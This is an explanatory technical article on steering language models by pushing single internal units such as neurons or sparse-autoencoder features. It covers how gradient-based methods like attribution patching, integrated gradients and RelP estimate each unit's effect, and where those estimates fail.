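# Steering language models through their internal units: estimating what each unit controls, and where single-unit steering fails

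## What an internal unit is and how it can be pushed

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record these activations and can also change some of them partway through, so that the rest of the computation uses the new values. Researchers call such changes steering when the aim is to change the model's behaviour. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

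Many steering methods change thousands of activations at once, but the narrowest kind changes only one internal variable, called a unit. If a single unit controlled whether a model answers in English or Chinese, an experimenter could switch the language precisely and with little computation. This requires knowing how the unit affects the output, which depends first of all on where the unit is in the model.

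### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The parts communicate through one running vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token, and every part of every layer adds its own output to it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

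h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this recursion and get a plain sum: the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. (The formulas leave out normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before each part takes it in. For small pushes the omission does little harm.)

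Steering relies on this additive structure. A vector that an experimenter adds has the same form as one that a layer adds, so later layers process it like any other input. It stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it. The stream has room for many such additions because its vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and, according to Elhage and colleagues, can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

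### Neurons and their write vectors

An MLP expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and then uses a matrix called the down-projection to bring the result back to the stream's size. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, measured after the nonlinearity. Papers on single-neuron interventions, such as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), often define a neuron as one coordinate of the down-projection's input, which is the same thing. One layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

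Each neuron owns one column of the down-projection matrix, and this column is its write vector. The output of the whole MLP is then a sum over neurons (some models add a constant):

MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which changes with the text, and vᵢ is its write vector, which does not. A neuron's reading part determines how active it is, and its writing part determines what that activity contributes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called these parts keys and values. They found that the keys correlate with recognisable patterns in the training text, and that the values, particularly in the upper layers, favour tokens likely to come right after those patterns.

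In the original transformer the reading part is simple. The model takes the dot product of the stream with one reading vector and replaces a negative result by zero. Such a neuron can add its write vector or stay silent, and nothing else. Most recent open models use a gated design called SwiGLU instead, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020); *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors, a gate vector g and an input vector u, and its activation is

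a = Swish(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the normalised stream and Swish(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z. For large positive z, Swish is close to z itself; for large negative z it is close to zero.

The second factor, u·x, can be positive or negative. Suppose g·x is 4, so the gate is open and Swish gives about 3.9. If u·x is 3, the activation is about +11.8, and the neuron adds 11.8 times its write vector to the stream. If u·x is −3, the neuron subtracts the same amount. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress this point in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They add that Swish is slightly negative for mildly negative inputs, so a nearly closed gate can let through a small activation whose sign is opposite to that of u·x.

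They also note that reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Which state of a gated neuron counts as "positive" is therefore an arbitrary result of training. Turning a neuron up has no built-in meaning, so the experimenter has to find out separately for each neuron which direction favours the desired behaviour.

### Features

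Neurons are the units built into the architecture, but many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. How much this matters is disputed (see *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)). The usual alternative is to learn new units with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z = σ(W_enc h + b), where σ is a nonlinear function, and its decoder rebuilds the original as ĥ = W_dec z. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty λ Σ|zᵢ|, which drives most entries of z to zero on any given token. Each entry of z is a feature, and its decoder column is its write vector. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually hold these columns at length one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty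 by shrinking the entries and lengthening the columns to match. For an autoencoder trained on the residual stream, pushing a feature means adding a multiple of its decoder column to the stream. The model itself never computes z, and features are only an imperfect description of its activations, fitted afterwards.

### Scoring the output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

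To say that a push "worked", one needs a number that scores the output. This is the behaviour measure, and a common choice is the difference between two logits. For verb agreement after "The keys to the cabinet" it could be

m = logit("are") − logit("is").

The difference is more informative than either logit alone, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities. It also gives the odds directly, since the model makes "are" eᵐ times as likely as "is". At m = 2, "are" is about seven times as likely, and when m is negative, "is" is more likely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports each effect as a share of the original margin, which makes effects comparable across prompts. A value of 1 means that the intervention made the two tokens equally likely, and a value above 1 means that it reversed the preference.

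A logit difference measures only the next token. For behaviour that shows up over a whole answer, such as its language or topic, experimenters have the model generate answers and count how many have the property. Counting is slower, and it can miss a push that changed the probabilities but not the outputs.

### Ways of pushing

The most direct intervention adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the stream at some layer, so that h becomes h + αv. If v is a neuron's write vector, adding α to the neuron's activation before the down-projection has the same effect, because the down-projection multiplies that activation by v. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) works this way, adding one constant to one coordinate at every token position in both the prompt and the generated text.

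Other interventions set the activation to a chosen value c or multiply it by a factor s. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) scales the activations of a selected group of neurons rather than a single one. Ablation is the case where c is zero or the unit's average activation over some collection of prompts. The average is often the fairer replacement, since later layers may depend on a contribution that is nearly always present. Another option is to set c to the neuron's activation on a different prompt.

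For a single neuron with activation a, write vector v and average activation ā, all of these come down to adding some multiple of v:

| Intervention | New activation | Net addition to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | a + α | αv |
| Setting | c | (c − a)v |
| Scaling | s × a | (s − 1)av |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −av |
| Mean ablation | ā | (ā − a)v |

The rows differ in how far they move the stream on a given token. Adding moves it the same distance on every token, while setting moves it further when the neuron's activation was further from c. Scaling does almost nothing on tokens where the neuron was barely active, so it is gentle but can't switch on a behaviour that the text does not already call for. Zero ablation is similarly limited, because ablating a neuron that is inactive on a prompt has no effect, even though raising its activation might change the output a great deal.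 Ablation therefore gives evidence about what the model was using on that text, but only indirect evidence about what a push would do.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, treats setting a neuron's activation and adding its vector to the stream as a single operation, because both move the stream along the same line. Liu makes an exception for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which normalise the MLP's output before it joins the stream. This caps how far changing one neuron's activation can move the stream, and adding the vector directly avoids the cap.

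Experiments also differ in the token positions where they intervene. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* intervenes only at the last token of the prompt, while *Your AI, On a Dial* intervenes at every position. The same strength can have quite different effects in these two cases, so a reported strength means little unless the layer and positions are reported too.

### Steering vectors from contrasting prompts

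The vector in h + αv need not belong to any unit. The earliest steering vectors came from optimisation. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recounts how he and his colleagues showed in 2019 that a recurrent language model with frozen weights would reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly if they added the right vector to its hidden states. They used gradient methods to find a separate vector for each sentence. In 2022 they did the same with GPT-2, a small transformer, and coined the term "steering vector". They then changed the sentiment of sentences using the difference between the average vector for positive restaurant reviews and the average for negative ones. At strengths 0.5 and 1.0 the sentence "the desserts were very bland" came back unchanged, and at 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". A strong push in the negative direction damaged the text, turning a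 sentence of praise into "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

Later work mostly skips the optimisation and takes the difference between activations directly. In the standard recipe, called difference-in-means, one runs the model on two sets of prompts, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite, records the stream at a chosen layer, and computes

v = average h on the first set − average h on the second.

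*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) makes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the prompts to the same length, runs the model on each, and subtracts one set of activations at a chosen layer from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the stream at the same layer while the model processes the user's text. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent without it. When used to turn positive film reviews negative, the method raised the success rate from 21 to 40 per cent, but perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose from 17 to 29.

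The experimenter's choice of prompts determines such a vector, which also picks up whatever else happens to differ between the two sets, such as length or tone. It usually overlaps with the write vectors of many units. Training fixes a single unit's write vector, so the experimenter chooses only which unit to push, where, and how hard. This is a severe restriction, and there may be no unit whose vector suits the purpose. But the size of the push is one number, which is easy to record and undo, and the unit has a definite place in the weights.

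### An early demonstration in translation models

Researchers were changing single activations to control text before large transformers existed. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Three translated English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three copied English. The models were small recurrent networks, two-layer LSTMs with 500 dimensions, which process a sentence word by word and lack a transformer's residual stream. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of the hidden state passed on by the encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence. This looser usage is common. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) apply the word to any single dimension of any component's output.

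The team first ranked neurons by importance without any labelled data. They reasoned that separately trained models would learn similar properties, so a neuron that correlates strongly with some neuron in another model probably matters. They tested the ranking by setting neurons to zero in an English–Spanish model. Erasing the top 50 lowered the model's BLEU, a standard score for agreement with reference translations, by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3.

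For control, they chose neurons differently, using a classifier to measure how well each neuron's activation predicted a grammatical property of the translated word. They then encoded a sentence, overwrote the chosen neurons at the word in question, and let the model translate from the altered state. The new activation was μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activations for the two values of the property, such as past and present tense, and β sets how far the new activation is from μ₁. They counted a trial as a success if the word's counterpart in the translation had the desired value of the property.

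| Change in the English–Spanish model | Neurons altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

These are the best rates from a sweep over values, and at that setting the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. Altering more than five neurons did not help with number or gender, and Bau and colleagues suspected that the network spreads those properties more widely than tense. Of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 became present, 85 stayed past, and 311 ended up with no tensed counterpart. In the opposite direction, 1,363 of 3,235 words lost their tense. In most failures, then, the push changed the output but did not produce the target tense.

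A 500-dimensional recurrent translator is very different from a current language model, so its success rates do not carry over. The experiment does show that before relying on a unit, one has to measure the sign, size and range of its effect, which together make up the unit's control over a behaviour. The sign is the direction in which a push moves the behaviour measure. In the English–Spanish model, one neuron was negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones, which the team could learn only by measuring it. The size matters because a unit's effect can have the right sign and still be too weak to change a word. The range is the set of push strengths over which the effect holds. When the team set that neuron to 0.125, "the interested parties" came out as a correct Spanish singular, *la parte interesada*. At 0.5 the output was still singular, but it was mistranslated as *gran útil*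 ("great useful").

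## Estimating control from gradients

The direct way to measure a unit's control is to push the unit, run the model again and see how the behaviour measure changes. This takes a separate run for every unit and every strength, and large models have too many units for that. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. The gradient gives an estimate of every unit's control at once.

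### One backward pass

A unit's activation affects the behaviour measure m through a chain of differentiable steps, so m has a derivative with respect to that activation. This derivative is the rate at which m changes as the activation increases. Deep-learning software computes derivatives with a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input. In training, the backward pass computes the derivative of a loss with respect to the weights. An experimenter studying units instead computes the derivative of m with respect to the activations, and a single pass gives it for every unit at every token position.

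For a neuron with write vector v, the derivative is a dot product:

∂m/∂a = v · ∇ₕm

Here ∇ₕm is the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. It lists how fast m rises with each entry of the stream. If the stream had only two entries, with v = (0.5, −0.2) and ∇ₕm = (0.8, 0.5), the derivative would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The same formula works for a feature of the residual stream if v is its decoder column. (Models that normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream need one more factor for neurons, which the software includes automatically.)

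The sign of the derivative shows which way the unit moves the output, so nobody has to guess which state of a gated neuron favours "are". Its size shows how sensitive the output is to the unit. Multiplying it by a planned change t in the activation gives the first-order effect:

predicted change in m = t × ∂m/∂a

In the earlier verb-agreement prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", m = 2, so "are" is about 7.4 times as likely as "is". If a neuron's derivative is 0.3, raising its activation by 2 should add 0.6 to m, which would make "are" about 13.5 times as likely as "is". Making the two verbs equally likely would require lowering m by 2, and so lowering the activation by about 6.7. This second prediction is less reliable because the derivative describes the model only near its current state, and the change in activation is more than three times as large as the first.

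The derivative also gives estimates for the other interventions. Zero ablation changes the activation by −a, so its predicted effect is −a × ∂m/∂a. For a push of size t at every token position, the predicted effect is t times the sum of the neuron's derivatives over the positions.

### Attribution patching

A natural size for the change is the difference between two prompts. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a unit's activation with its value on a second prompt, and records how m changes. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, predicts the result without doing the replacement:

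predicted effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The activation a and the derivative come from the first prompt, and a′ comes from the second. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit. Suppose the second prompt is "The key to the cabinet", and three neurons have these invented values:

| Neuron | ∂m/∂a | a ("keys") | a′ ("key") | Predicted effect on m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.60 |
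| B | −0.05 | 1.0 | 13.0 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neurons A and B contribute equally to the difference between the prompts, although the output is six times as sensitive to A. Neuron C scores zero because its activation is the same on both prompts, but it changes the output most per unit of activation and could be the best of the three to steer with. Attribution patching was designed to find the units behind an existing difference, whereas for steering, the derivative on its own also matters.

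### Curvature

The first-order effect follows a straight line that touches the true curve at the current activation. A closer approximation includes the bend of the curve:

change in m ≈ αt + ½βt²

In this formula, t is the strength of the push, α is the derivative (in h + αv, it was the strength), and β is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes.

A negative β produces saturation. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.1, the gradient estimate for the effect of a push of 2 is 1.0, and including curvature lowers it to 0.8. For a push of 5 the two estimates are 2.5 and 1.25, and for a push of 10 they are 5 and 0. The quadratic formula is also only a local approximation, and real effects often level off instead of falling back to zero. In either case, the gradient greatly overestimates the effect of a strong push.

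The gradient can also underestimate a unit's effect. Suppose α = 0, β = 0.5 and t = 4. The first-order effect is zero, but the quadratic term is ½ × 0.5 × 16 = 4, enough to multiply the odds between the two tokens by about 55. A push of −4 also raises m by 4, so reversing the push does not reverse the effect. Discarding units with small gradients would exclude this one, and some real neurons do steer the output even though their gradient is near zero.

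Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is that a nonlinear function is flat at the current activation but not at the new one. This typically happens in attention, where a softmax sets how much one token position draws on another. When an attention weight is already close to 1, small changes to the softmax's inputs barely affect it, though a large change could redirect the attention entirely.

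Gradients can also miss a unit when its effects nearly cancel. A unit can raise m directly but lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is +0.2. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent puts it at −2.0 and the total at zero. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. This recovers some of the missed units, but taking absolute values removes the sign, which is still needed for steering.

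One recommended approach is to rank the units by the effect estimated from the gradient, then patch a shortlist of the top ones to measure their actual effects. Patching reveals which effects the gradient overestimated, but units whose effects it underestimated never make the shortlist. Patching random subsets of the remaining units puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

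### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error and traced it to its source. For a single unit, their analysis splits the error into the term ½βt² and a remainder that grows with the cube of the push. They also define a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the first-order effect:

R = |βt| / (2|α|)

In the saturation example, R is 0.2 at a push of 2 and reaches 1 at a push of 10, where the error is as large as the estimate. When the first-order effect is exactly zero, R is undefined, and Zhang and Wang use a bound on the absolute error instead. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, a cut-off of 0.3 identified 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

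Zhang and Wang found that β depends mainly on the rest of the network rather than on the nonlinearity at the unit itself, which would be easy to compute. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local curvature left errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. They therefore compute the network's curvature along the push, with one extra backward pass per component. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and correct at each one.

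The table shows the average error for the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Attention heads are the separate parallel parts of an attention layer.

| Task | Gradient alone | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Comparing numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
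| Recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on two tasks but barely helps on factual recall, so higher-order effects must account for most of the error there. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the one-step version increased the error from 22 to 47 per cent, but the five-step version reduced it to 18 per cent.

For neurons measured after the nonlinearity, the correction reduced the error by only 2 to 7 per cent. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the model's almost linear response to such neurons. This is encouraging for estimating the effects of neuron steering from gradients, but the tests changed activations only by as much as they differ between two prompts, and steering often changes them more.

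### Integrated gradients

If the slope changes along the way, one can average it over the whole path. This method is called integrated gradients. For a unit whose activation moves from a′ to a, it computes

IG = (a − a′) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a at [a′ + s(a − a′)] ds

where s runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end. In practice one evaluates the derivative at n evenly spaced points and takes the mean. The unit with zero gradient shows the benefit. Its slope is 0.5t, which averages 1 between t = 0 and t = 4, and multiplying by the distance gives the correct effect of 4. Ten steps that each use the slope at the end of the step give 4.4.

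When only one unit is moved, the integral equals the true effect, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. But using a separate path for every unit would take more computation than measuring the effects directly. Even for just the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps per head would take about 25 days of GPU time per task. Faster versions move many units along the path together, and their scores for individual units are again approximations.

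### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the single backward pass and changes the derivative. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's outputs. The forward pass stays as it is. In the backward pass, the software treats certain quantities as constants at the values they had on this prompt: the attention weights, the factor by which normalisation rescales the stream, and the sigmoid inside Swish. The score has the same form as attribution patching:

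RelP = (a′ − a) × ∂m_frozen/∂a

Freezing the sigmoid matters where the local slope is misleading. Swish(z), which is z times a sigmoid, has a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so the ordinary gradient through the gate vanishes even though the gate's output is nonzero. With the sigmoid frozen, the slope is about 0.22, which equals the average slope of Swish between −1.28 and 0. The frozen derivative therefore behaves like integrated gradients on a path from zero, without the extra gradient evaluations along the path.

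Gated neurons need one more rule, because they multiply two factors that both depend on the stream. If the factors are 3 and 4, their product is 12. Multiplying each factor by the product's derivative with respect to that factor and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, which counts the product twice. The half rule divides the gradient by two at every such product, so the scores add up to the right total.

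Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on 100 prompts in which the model had to pick the right name. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.956 for RelP but only 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. These scores were for the outputs of whole layers, so they are weak evidence about single neurons.

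RelP's slope isn't the true slope, so it can be wrong about the effect of a very small push, which the ordinary gradient gives correctly by definition. It also can't predict that normalisation will dampen a strong push, because it holds the rescaling factor fixed. RelP is better suited to finding important units than to calculating the effect of a given steering strength.

### Finding the neurons behind verb agreement

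*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough test of these methods on single neurons. The team asked how many units are needed to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts followed four patterns, from "The parents" (followed by "are" or "is") to sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Each prompt had a partner with the subject or verb in the other number. They scored the units on 300 pairs and held back 40 for testing, using the difference between the two verbs' logits as m.

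After scoring, they kept the k highest-ranked units as a circuit, meaning a part of the network that supposedly does the task. A unit at two token positions counted as two. They then ran two tests that use mean ablation:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the value when everything is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0 and m₀ is 0.2. If keeping only the circuit gives 2.8, faithfulness is 2.6/2.8, or 0.93. If ablating the circuit gives 0.3, completeness is 0.1/2.8, or 0.04. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

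Earlier comparisons suggested that circuits of neurons must be far larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues noticed that those comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output vector, after the down-projection, as neurons. When they instead used the activations before the down-projection, circuits became about 100 times smaller at the same quality. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, while nothing in the architecture gives a single entry of the output vector its own role.

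With integrated gradients and ten backward passes, somewhat fewer features than neurons were still needed. With RelP and one backward pass, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap between neurons and features trained on MLP outputs. Neuron activations also had an advantage over MLP outputs in Gemma 2, at both 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama when units were scored with a′ set to zero instead of with paired prompts.

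The selected neurons encoded information relevant to the task. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject and the preposition were mostly in middle layers and encoded whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last token before the verb, the important neurons were in the final layers and encoded the verb's number. One of the top neurons at the subject responds to plural nouns in several languages.

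RelP's advantage is smaller for larger components. One public benchmark scores connections between attention heads and MLP layers, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random selection gets 0.74. On Llama 3.1, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both averaged 0.08.

The faithfulness and completeness tests both rely on ablation, so they show that a set of units carries a behaviour, but not that pushing one of those units changes the behaviour.

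### Steering the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues tested pushes in a second experiment, with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then to Austin. RelP identified 257 neurons for this question. The team chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including groups for Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

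They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Multiplying the activations of the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, left the top answer unchanged.

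One neuron in layer 23 could change the model's answer on its own. It had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its automatically generated description concerned the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the 50 questions, scaling this neuron by some factor between 0 and 2 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin".

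The team thus used a gradient-based score to find a single neuron with a large and sensible effect. But they picked neurons by their descriptions and chose a factor for each group, so the experiment does not show how often steering a high-scoring neuron succeeds. They also did not compare each neuron's score with the size of the change that steering it produced.

### Predictions for one unit and for many

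A small exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B compared gradient predictions with measured effects, using attribution patching on neurons. It copied activations from a prompt about San Francisco into the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", to raise the logit for "Sacramento" relative to "Austin". In one trial in layer 19, the gradient predicted a gain of 7.7, and the measured gain was 5.7. A single neuron accounted for most of the predicted effect. In further trials across several layers, predictions matched the results when the project changed few neurons but were too high when it changed many. Reversing the direction of the changes reversed the effect in all 12 runs, so the predicted sign was more reliable than the predicted size. The project took about 20 hours and used essentially one pair of prompts, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere.

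The second-order expansion explains why the error should grow as an experimenter pushes more units at once. The first-order prediction is the sum of the units' separate effects, but the true change also includes a term for every pair of units, because pushing one unit can change the effects of the others. Suppose every unit adds 0.2 to m and every pair subtracts 0.005. Five units form 10 pairs, so the prediction of 1.0 is too high by 0.05. Fifty units form 1,225 pairs, so the prediction is 10 but the true change is about 3.9. An experimenter who selects a set of units from a table of gradients therefore has to measure the effect of the whole set.

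### From one token to a whole response

A difference between two tokens' logits cannot capture a property such as writing in verse, and a count of verse responses has no useful gradient. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduced Generative Causal Mediation, which replaces the two tokens with two complete responses.

The model first answers a question such as "What is time?" twice, once with an instruction to use prose and once with an instruction to use verse, and the experimenter saves both answers. The behaviour measure is then

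m = log P(verse answer | prose prompt) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt)

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model can compute this for a saved text without generating new text, and the result is differentiable. One backward pass therefore gives the derivative of m with respect to every component, so attribution patching works as before.

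Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied this to attention heads in three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. They ranked the heads and steered the highest-ranked ones with difference-in-means vectors. A larger language model judged the responses, and each counted as a success only if it got top marks for being in verse, relevant and fluent. The table shows the success rate for verse, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. The "classifier" column gives results for heads chosen by how well a simple classifier could detect the style from their activations.

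| Model | Real patching | Attribution patching | Classifier | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The gradient estimate did as well as measurements that need far more computation. Both scored 0.40 on average across all behaviours and steering methods in the study, compared with 0.34 for the classifier and 0.27 for random heads. The gradient estimate's advantage over the classifier depends on the steering method. When the team overwrote the heads' activations with their average on verse prompts, the heads selected with the classifier did better for verse on Qwen (0.45 against 0.18) and SOLAR (0.33 against 0.10). On creative-writing prompts from another dataset, steering the best heads produced verse in 20 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

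The formula applies equally to neurons and features, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested only attention heads, each of which carries many numbers. The measure also depends on the saved answers. It rises when one particular poem about time becomes more likely, so a unit that led the model to write a different poem might score poorly. Anyone who uses the measure to choose a unit still has to let the model write freely and check the output.

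## Reading a unit's effect from its weights, its connections and one test push

A gradient measures how a unit affects a quantity the experimenter has already chosen, such as the preference for "are" over "is". Often the experimenter has only a label for the unit and doesn't yet know what it does. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse-autoencoder features, labels one feature of the small open model Gemma-2-2B "Currency and exchange rates", which suggests that raising it would make the model write about money. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Input to Output* that raising it promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican".

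### What makes a unit fire and what it does

The label accurately describes the passages in which the feature is highly active, or "fires", which do mention currencies. But steering depends on what the feature's write vector does to the output once it is in the residual stream.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the text that activates a feature differs in meaning from the tokens the feature promotes. For each feature, an automated agent wrote one description of the activating text and another of the tokens whose logits rise when the feature is increased. Both descriptions passed the team's tests for 215 features. The two descriptions had the same meaning for 29 per cent of these features and different but clearly connected meanings for 64 per cent. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The team found no connection for the remaining 7 per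 cent, such as a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry". Two researchers who sorted a sample of 40 features into these classes agreed on 70 per cent of them, so the boundaries between the classes are not sharp.

There is also a mathematical reason not to infer a unit's effect from when it fires. Suppose two entries of the stream, x and y, are always equal in the recorded text, and the behaviour measure m is always twice their value. The formulas m = 2x and m = 3y − x both fit the recordings exactly. But raising only x by 1 raises m by 2 under the first formula and lowers it by 1 under the second, so the recordings don't determine even the sign of the effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Correlations, differences between averages and classifier weights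 all come from recordings, so they can't determine the effect of a push in a direction the recordings don't cover. Gradients can, because they come from the model's own computation.

Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four combinations of model and autoencoder. When an ablation changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while a regression of the output on the feature's activation was right in only 17 to 35 per cent. The regression did worse than a coin toss, probably in part because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fire only earlier in the prompt.

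In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical link to the output barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

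### Projecting the write vector onto the vocabulary

The cheapest way to estimate a unit's effect uses only the weights. Let uₜ be the unembedding's row for token t. Leaving normalisation aside, adding a write vector v to the final stream at strength α changes that token's logit by

α × (uₜ · v)

Computing uₜ · v for every token and sorting the results gives a list of the tokens that the unit promotes most. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020 for reading the stream, and researchers now also apply it to write vectors.

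In the two-entry stream from the gradient example, v = (0.5, −0.2). Suppose the row for "are" is (1.0, 0.5) and the row for "is" is (0.2, 0.3). At strength 1, the unit adds 0.40 to the logit of "are" and 0.04 to the logit of "is", so m rises by 0.36. The gradient in that example was 0.30. The difference of 0.06 comes from the later layers, which change their outputs in response to the added vector. The logit lens ignores that response.

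Pushing a unit in the opposite direction reverses the order of its token list, so lowering its activation promotes the tokens at the bottom. Both ends of the list matter for a gated neuron because its activation can be positive or negative.

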